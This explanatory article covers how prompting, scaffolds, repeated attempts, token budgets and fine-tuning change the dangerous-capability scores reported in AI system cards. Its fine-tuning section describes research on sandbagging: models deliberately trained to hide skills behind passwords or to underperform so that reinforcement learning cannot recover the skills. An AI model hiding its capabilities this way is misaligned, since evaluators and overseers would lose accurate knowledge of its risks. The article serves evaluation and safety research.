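# How elicitation effort and spurious failures affect the dangerous-capability results in AI system cards

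## How does a system card arrive at a dangerous-capability number?

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do, what risks it poses and how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics ranging from weapons-related knowledge and hacking to everyday harmlessness and how the model behaves when it uses tools on its own, while Google divides its material between a model card and a separate safety and security report. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in Google's model card and 217 in the report.

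A central part of a system card is its capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it tries rather than what it tends to do. Some of these are dangerous-capability tests, which measure how far a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Developers run them largely because they have promised to. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites the developers' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also gives a reason for publishing the results: governments and outside researchers need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little.

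System cards usually report the result as a percentage, which measures how a model performed in a particular test setup. The percentage can be too low if something in the setup kept the model from showing an ability it had, or too high if the model scored points without the ability the testers meant to measure.

### How developers compare a score with a threshold

A score of 55% on a virology test is hard to interpret without knowing which score would be worrying. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert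 develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, one route to Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, also without human intervention. Anthropic similarly separates CB-1, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones.

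Developers mostly measure dangerous capabilities with proxy tests. OpenAI, for example, uses 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who scored 22.1% on average; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score to 31%, treated it as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and made it the test's "indicative threshold". GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. It passed the threshold on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level, one of them only after a correction for refusals, and OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution.

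OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) keeps separate groups of tests for the two capability levels in biology. Numerical thresholds are harder to set for the Critical level. For three new tests of biological prediction, OpenAI based the thresholds largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting them is difficult.

People make the final decision about a model's risk level, even when its score passes an indicative threshold. In its system card for o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) described its procedure at the time. When a score met or approached an indicator, a Safety Advisory Group analysed the data further and then decided the risk level. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to limit their own discretion more. They say a developer should state which range of scores would "rule in" a capability of concern and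 which would "rule out" that capability, and should disclose whether it chose these ranges before running the test. Without this information, readers cannot tell how close a model came. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had left unclear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

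### Which version of the model

For the o1 system card, OpenAI tested the model on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, hacking-competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string of text. The model could use the hacking tools in Kali Linux and had 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 46.0% of the high-school puzzles, 13.0% of the college ones and 13.0% of the professional ones. The test settings were choices, and different ones could have produced different percentages from the same model.

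The developer first chooses which version of the model to test. The o1 in the hacking test was a near-final version, and the production version's exact numbers could differ. Versions differ mainly in their safety training. A pre-mitigation model is a research version without the safety training that the released model receives. A post-mitigation model has the safety training that the developer intends for release. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without refusing, for use in testing. These differences can affect scores because a model normally earns no mark for a question it declines to answer, even if it knows the answer.

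However, removing refusals can also affect how well a model performs. When OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could predict the effect of small changes to a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, on a scale where higher is better. On a test of predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version did better, scoring 0.45 to the ordinary model's 0.42. The gaps are small, but they show why a helpful-only score isn't necessarily the maximum.

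Safety training changes the model itself, while other safeguards operate outside it. For example, in the o1 card, OpenAI listed classifiers (programs that monitor traffic and warn or block) and the suspension of users who misuse the service. Testers can switch off a classifier without changing the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one underlying model on requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. An early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused, while every variant with full production safeguards always refused. A tester with access only to the production variants could not have known how little the model's own training contributed to the refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

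The same separation can appear across a product range. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable than on Mythos.

### From the prompt to the final percentage

The prompt, the text that sets the task, can change a score because a model has to follow the instructions before it can show any skill. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview solved 25% of the college-level hacking puzzles, almost twice o1's share. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

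The form of the questions matters as much. In 2024, o1 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions in a format where the model picks a single answer. Almost two years later, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed, scored 55.78%. By then OpenAI was giving credit only when the model selected every true statement and no false one. The question set had also shrunk from 350 to 322, and Astra refused to answer some of the remaining questions. The main change between the two results was in the test, so the lower score isn't good evidence of a decline in virology skill.

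Results also depend on the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. For the o1 card, OpenAI ran some biology-related tasks both with its own scaffolds and with one from the testing company Ranger that lets a model use a web browser. A smaller model, o1-mini, placed a DNA order in 100% of runs with the browser and 0% without it. But o1 fetched a virus genome from a public database in 83% of runs without the browser and 17% with it. Each rate comes from about ten runs of a single task, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, a tester who had tried only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the two models.

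Testers also cap the number of steps a model can take, or the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. With a cap of 60 rounds, an attempt that is one command away from the flag at round 60 scores zero, the same as an attempt that made no progress. A cap lowers the score only if it stops attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

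When one success is enough to count a task as solved, as in the pass@k measure, more attempts can raise a score but cannot lower it. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts.

The model's work then has to be graded. A hacking puzzle with a hidden string is easy to grade, but long written answers need a judge. For its biology questions in 2024, OpenAI used another AI model as the judge and checked its grades against those of a biosecurity expert. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a rigid answer key that allows no alternative units can reject good answers, while a lenient one can reward guesswork. Even a published test's grader may need repair. OpenAI concluded that the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, another test of hacking skill, could not accurately trace an attack to its root cause, and added an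 AI agent that audits the solver's work.

Finally, evaluators combine the individual scores into one number. An average describes typical performance, while a maximum shows the most worrying output, and McCaslin and colleagues expect both to be informative in most cases. Some tests combine the two. ExploitBench gives a model full credit for a software flaw if any one of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice, then averages over 41 flaws. A model can therefore score 100% even if most of its attempts fail.

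The way testers count refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI tests tacit laboratory knowledge, which practitioners rarely write down, with 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted refusals and answers that held back for safety reasons as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI calls such adjusted figures a conservative upper bound, since a model would probably get some of the refused questions wrong. Astra's score if it had answered every question lies somewhere between the two figures, so the results don't show whether it would have reached the 80% threshold.

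### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that fails to break into a test system may lack the ability, or it may have had the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a successful test establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failed one doesn't establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best that the model can do.

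A pass can be stronger evidence about a model's ability than a fail, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a model with the ability passes a test half the time, and a model without it passes by luck 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 50, while a fail only cuts them roughly in half. Now suppose that the testers improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). If a model with the ability now passes 95% of the time, a fail cuts the odds by a factor of about 20, ten times as much as before, entirely because of the better elicitation.

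Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case involving GPT-4 Turbo and CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. The model at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common class of memory flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Results from one benchmark and one kind of flaw can't establish how large such gaps usually are, but they do show that a model can score far below its limit.

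A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test was easy and the testers tried hard to get the model to pass. McCaslin and colleagues point out that evaluators can read a poor result on a very easy test as a clear sign of weakness, since a capable model would be expected to pass it under almost any setup. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that current methods cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities at all therefore goes further than the argument requires.

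In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case", using custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". It warned that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that OpenAI and its outside testers had not observed. The Astra card of September 2026 contains almost the same warning.

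A lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, and OpenAI had doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model was given the description of a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, but failed to build a working attack. It then recalled a different published flaw from its training and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra's ability was therefore real, although memory may have contributed to its 100% score on the original test.

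## How much do prompts, tools and extra attempts change the score?

Testers can raise a model's score without retraining it by rewording the prompt, supplying better tools, redesigning the scaffold, or allowing more steps and attempts. An early experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, shows the combined effect. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 high-school hacking puzzles from the InterCode-CTF benchmark. With a basic scaffold, the model solved 26 puzzles when given one attempt at each and 43 when given ten. With a redesigned scaffold and five attempts, it solved 79.

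Turtayev and colleagues' headline comparison of their best result, 95%, with 29% and 72% in earlier work is less informative. The 29% came from Google DeepMind's test of a different model, Gemini 1.0, and the 72% came from the full set of 100 puzzles, including 15 that Turtayev and colleagues had removed, mostly because they relied on unavailable internet resources. The model may also have memorized some puzzles during training. In one case, the agent used a web address from a different puzzle. But GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 26 puzzles, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

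### Wording and worked examples

Testers can word a prompt to prevent a known mistake, or include a worked example (a solved task) to show the model what form a good answer takes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a competitor who spent 17 hours on an agent for a hacking contest. Most of his prompt changes discouraged the model from guessing the flag, made it inspect the puzzle before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools that were easier for it to use. The agent solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, but we can't tell how much the wording contributed without a run on the original prompts.

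A model can also rewrite its own prompt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download. After each failed attempt, the model used the transcript to write a better prompt for the next one. On 36 InterCode puzzles, this worked better than the same number of plain retries. The model solved 58% of the puzzles when it had one attempt at each. Wei and colleagues raised that by more than 40%, to at least 81%, for less than $36 of computing. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, since the 58% was measured with only one.

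Ordinary users may get less out of a model than expert testers do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a live hacking contest in which people worked with AI assistants. The players' poor prompting and failure to supply context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did.

### Tools that suit the model

Developers train models to request tools in a particular format. The scaffold reads each request, runs the command and returns the output. If the scaffold is built for a different format, a correct command can fail because the scaffold can't read it.

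Turtayev and colleagues changed one part of their best scaffold at a time to estimate how much format and other factors mattered. The full version used o1-preview for planning and GPT-4o for reasoning and actions, with 30 turns and five attempts per puzzle.

| Change to the full scaffold | Puzzles solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o does the planning | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
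| No additional software packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| The benchmark's own command format | 73 |
| The smaller GPT-4o-mini does the reasoning and actions | 71 |

The full scaffold used OpenAI's structured output feature, which helped GPT-4o write valid commands and submit flags in the correct form. With the benchmark's own format instead, the agent solved eight fewer puzzles, a larger drop than from any other change except the switch to a weaker model. The smaller differences may partly be chance, because the same agent could solve a puzzle in one attempt and fail it in the next. Five attempts also gave the model several chances to work around a missing package or a short time limit, so the same defect could lower the score more in a test that allows only one attempt.

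Tool problems are common in other tests too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from published evaluations. In some, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.

How much a tool helps depends on the task. In a joint test of o1 before its release by the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the US institute gave the model a Python interpreter with packages for analysing DNA. With these tools, o1 did significantly better on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, where many answers depend on exact counting or matching that a short program can do. It did only marginally better on 33 questions about multi-step cloning procedures. A biology score without tools can therefore understate what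 a user with ordinary software could achieve, by an amount that varies even within one benchmark.

### Scaffold design

Many scaffolds use a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. Designers can add a planning step, a second model that gives advice, or a way to compare possible actions before choosing one.

Comparing possible actions may help because a model can know the right move without ranking it first, as Google DeepMind had observed in its own hacking tests. Turtayev and colleagues tried a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposed five commands at each turn. The scaffold ran each command from the same starting point, by resetting the environment and replaying the earlier commands, and an evaluator kept the two most promising results. This method did no better than the loop with a planning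 step, and worse than several fresh attempts with plain ReAct. Turtayev and colleagues thought the puzzles were too straightforward for it to help. The method also depends on an evaluator that can recognise progress partway through a puzzle, but a flag confirms success only at the end.

A single team can easily miss a better agent design. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov opened a hacking contest to outside AI teams. They had set the difficulty so that Palisade's own planning agent would solve about half of the puzzles. It solved 14 of 20, while four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to build, and another took 17. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, modified only with a prompt for hacking puzzles. The agents may have used different underlying models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. But Palisade would have underestimated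 what AI agents could do if it had relied on its own design.

A scaffold that works well in one test can also do poorly in another. At a larger contest a week later, the agent that had taken 500 hours solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two thirds of the puzzles required interacting with external machines, and Petrov and Volkov explained that Palisade had not designed its setup for that.

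More specialised scaffolds don't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, compared the developers' own coding tools with METR's simpler default scaffolds. Neither tool did better, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that usually fails a puzzle may still solve it eventually. Suppose that it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of failing once is 1 − p. The probability of failing twice in a row is (1 − p)², and the probability of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. In every other case the model succeeds at least once, so:

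pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 46%. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, and it would take 45 attempts to reach a 90% chance.

The formula applies to a single task, and it can be badly wrong when p is an average over many tasks. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, and the average success rate per attempt was 34.5%. The formula predicts from that average that o1 would solve more than 98% of the challenges within ten attempts, but o1 solved 45%. This is because extra attempts help only with tasks that a model solves sometimes, and o1 solved about a dozen of the challenges every time and 22 of them never.

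Testers also have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. A common method, which Wei and colleagues used, is to calculate how often a random selection of k runs would include a success. They report that OpenAI computed 12-attempt scores for o3 and o4-mini from 16 runs. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, a random 12 of them will include it 75% of the time, so the task contributes 0.75 to the score. A single lucky run or grading mistake can therefore greatly change a task's result.

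### When can an attacker use the extra attempts?

A high pass@k helps an attacker only if he can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy when the goal is to find a flag in a hacking challenge, and real break-ins often give a similarly clear signal, such as access to a restricted database. US AISI and UK AISI therefore reported success over several attempts on tasks where a user could efficiently check the result.

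A laboratory protocol is much harder to check. Suppose that a model writes 12 protocols, each with a 5% chance of working. There is a 46% chance that at least one works, but a novice may be unable to tell which. If he has the time and materials to try only one, and picks it at random, his chance of success is still 5%. If he can try three, it is 14%. His chance depends on how many protocols he can test, which may be far fewer than the model can write. An expert who can rule out bad protocols by reading them would do better.

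Users can choose an answer in other ways, such as taking the model's most common answer. When the US institute did this with 20 answers per question, o1 matched human experts on the cloning questions. This method helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so it would often fail when the model is right 5% of the time.

A larger study by researchers at the UK institute also found that a clear signal helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen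 and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

Hacking doesn't always allow repeated attempts either. An attacker can analyse a copy of a program on his own computer as often as he likes, but a live login page may lock the account after several failures, and a network may block his address. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a target that the attacker can't reset as allowing only one attempt. For such a target, the single-attempt score is more relevant than a score over 12 attempts.

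### Step and token budgets

With a larger budget of steps or tokens, a model can explore more of the system, recover from mistakes and try another approach. The gain stops if the model gets stuck. Wei and colleagues saw their agent repeat the same command without making progress. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can also limit the benefit. McFadyen and colleagues dealt with this by having the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens.

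Testers can measure how a token budget affects the score without repeating the test at every budget. They run each attempt up to a high limit and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For any smaller budget, they count only the successes that fell within it, which gives a curve of success against tokens. This assumes the model would work the same way under a smaller budget, which may not be true if it knows its budget and plans around it.

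Success rates on hacking tasks keep rising over a wide range of token budgets. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger budgets than usual in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added a hypothetical 4 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17.

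This pattern makes it hard to say where a model's limit lies. McFadyen and colleagues plotted ten models' scores on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. Runs with large token budgets aren't necessarily expensive, though. UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run at that limit and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Most of the cost of a full evaluation comes from running many tasks several times each.

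UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, found that the tokens needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take, although with a lot of variation. A task that would take a person an hour typically took an agent millions of tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying ones. For example, The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The simulation also appears in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026) by Folkerts and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues cite for the finding that cyber agents improve log-linearly with token use.

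Other kinds of work benefit less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Spending more money and tokens raised success on Cybench, though the size of the gain varied between models. On BOTS v1, higher spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some other models. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found almost no gain on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, when they raised the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

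The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. UK AISI reports that moving from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points on the same benchmarks, but they started at the top of the usual range, at about 16 million and 7.3 million tokens, when most of the benefit had already come. A claim that more compute didn't help is therefore hard to interpret without both the starting and final budgets.

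### Do newer models need less elicitation?

Testers' effort may matter less for newer models, which follow instructions better and make fewer basic mistakes. Some of the evidence supports this. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could add little to their scores on those tasks. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning effort, so more reasoning could not raise it.

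Restarting has also become less useful. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks in this comparison. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, three recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This is consistent with the pass@k formula, which assumes that adding attempts doesn't change each attempt's chance of success. Here each of the ten attempts got only a tenth of the tokens, which wasn't enough for some problems. The trend is based on only six models, and only 12 of the problems came from FrontierMath.

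But the general claim is wrong, because newer models in the same study usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more consistently. The gain from fresh starts shrank partly because these models made better use of one long run. A tester who takes the smaller gain as a reason to put less effort into elicitation, and keeps the token limit low, could miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

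UK AISI's time-horizon estimates also rise with larger token budgets. The institute defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite UK AISI described in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. The larger budget also made progress over the previous year look about 60% faster.

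Even very large token budgets may not be enough for the hardest tests. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt at simulated network attacks, and expected that a larger budget would improve the results further. The model failed to complete one simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-style IT sections, so its failure is little evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

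## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Better prompts, better tools and larger budgets leave the model unchanged, so they may barely improve the results of a model that declines every question on a topic or has learned to answer worse than it could. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, known as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

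Fine-tuning can raise a test score by removing refusals, by bringing out a skill the model has but doesn't show, or by teaching it a new skill. Suppose a model scores 20% on a virology test before fine-tuning and 50% after. If the original model refused many of the questions, or knew the answers but still got them wrong, then 20% was too low and 50% is a better measurement of what it could do. If the model learned the virology from the training examples, 20% may have been accurate for the original model, because the increase came from knowledge it didn't have before fine-tuning.

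A skill that a model learns only through fine-tuning can still matter when a developer decides whether to release the model. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, so the risk of releasing it includes whatever attackers could afford to teach it. People who use a model only through the developer's service can't retrain it unless the developer offers that option.

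### How testers tell a hidden skill from a new one

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues propose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply much of the ability the tester wants to measure.

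Training examples raise the same problem, which evaluators can limit by using very few of them. A model can't learn much virology from a single worked answer, so a large gain from one example suggests the model already had most of the knowledge.

A stricter method is to train the model on some facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this method to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, then retrained it on four fifths of the supposedly lost facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts gave few clues to one another (one set consisted of the years of major historical events), so the retraining could hardly have taught the model the answers. Yet it restored at least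 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge remained because it includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but most of the knowledge was clearly still in the weights.

The method works less well for skills, because practice on one task can help with another. Deeb and Roger had to filter a set of questions on hazardous knowledge partly because some tested skills. Hacking puzzles have the same problem, since a model trained on one web attack may learn a technique that solves another. Testers can give the same training to a comparison model that lacks the skill and see how much its score rises, but they rarely know for certain what a model lacks. Researchers have therefore built models with skills they deliberately hid.

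### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They started with models of about 7 billion weights, most of which they first made better at the task. They then trained each model on examples that gave a strong answer if the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answer if it didn't. The weaker model usually had only 1 billion weights. An ordinary prompt would then reveal only the weak performance, but the researchers could measure the full skill by adding the password.

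The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password. They used four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred good demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains far less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

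The effect also spread beyond the subjects in the examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas. Training on one subject usually helped with others even when each had its own password, though results varied between MMLU subjects. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked had little effect.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which suits cases where a tester can recognise a correct answer but can't write one. It recovered most of the locked model's skill at writing code and explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few successes to reward. When the locked model produced only random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

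Fine-tuning on more examples didn't make up for poor demonstrations. The researchers took some examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models trained on these ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations didn't fully recover the locked skill of explaining errors in code. The model had learned this skill through reinforcement learning, which had probably taken it further than imitating the reference answers could.

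A password lock may be easier to undo than a skill that is hidden for other reasons, because the lock is a simple switch added to a finished model by a short round of training. To check how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking these still worked, but it took two to four times as many examples. A second difference, which is harder to test, is that most of the locked models had just had extra training in the hidden skill. This may have made it easier to recover than a neglected skill would be in an ordinary model.

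### Later tests with other locks and other keys

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden skills from models. Some of the models had password locks, and others had also gone through circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen topics. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

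Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because testers did it in the wrong way. Their own version compares the model's internal activity when it answers well with its activity when it holds back. The difference gives a direction v, of length one, in the space of possible activity. If h is the model's activity at some point, h·v measures how far it lies along that direction. The method removes this component and puts in the value t that is typical of good answers:

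new h = h − (h·v)v + tv

Ordinary steering adds a vector to h but doesn't set the resulting value along v. That value matters because the lock behaved like a switch with a threshold. In one small model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked, and accuracy stayed low until the value passed roughly 30. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores.

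With the right value, Le and colleagues recovered between 94% and 101% of that difference on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. They recovered 99%, 94% and 44% on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method failed on models with circuit-breaking.

The method is probably less useful to an outside tester than these results suggest. Le and colleagues ran the password-locked models with the password to learn what good answers looked like inside them. A tester who suspects a hidden skill doesn't have the password and needs another way to get good answers, such as a few correct examples. Fine-tuning in the 2024 experiments worked without any help from the password.

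Reinforcement learning is less dependable than the 2024 results suggested. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks by following a particular strategy. The models still did well on related tasks, but reinforcement learning then failed to restore their scores, because it can strengthen only what the model tries. If a model makes eight attempts at a task and avoids the good approach in all of them, every attempt gets the same low reward and there is no better attempt to reinforce. The password-locked models of 2024 had imitated a weak model that sometimes succeeded, so there was usually a success to reward. Supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the skills that reinforcement learning had missed, because the demonstrations supplied the good behaviour.

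### What fine-tuning added on hacking and biology tests

The hidden skills in these experiments were mostly harmless, and the researchers knew they were there. Two 2025 studies measured how much fine-tuning raises scores on dangerous-capability tests, where nobody knows the highest score a model could reach.

In the hacking study by Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder attempted 54 practice puzzles from the InterCode-CTF benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its 33 successful attempts. The fine-tuned model beat the original on 36 separate test puzzles, whether it had one attempt at each or several. No outside expert or stronger model supplied the solutions, so the training can't have added outside hacking knowledge. The model may still have improved through practice, since the practice and test puzzles came from the same competition for high-school students.

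Further training made the model's answers more alike. This raised its single-attempt score on the practice puzzles but lowered its score over many attempts, because a model that keeps trying the same approach gains less from each new try. A tester who looks only at pass@12 could therefore miss an improvement in single attempts. An attacker can train the model for that improvement before approaching a target he can't reset.

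For an attacker with less than $36 to spend, fine-tuning helped less than letting the model rewrite its own prompt. Fine-tuning costs more up front because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and then check which version of the model works best.

OpenAI ran a study with a far larger budget before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff, strong training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They produced one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with its refusals removed, and other versions trained specifically for biology or hacking.

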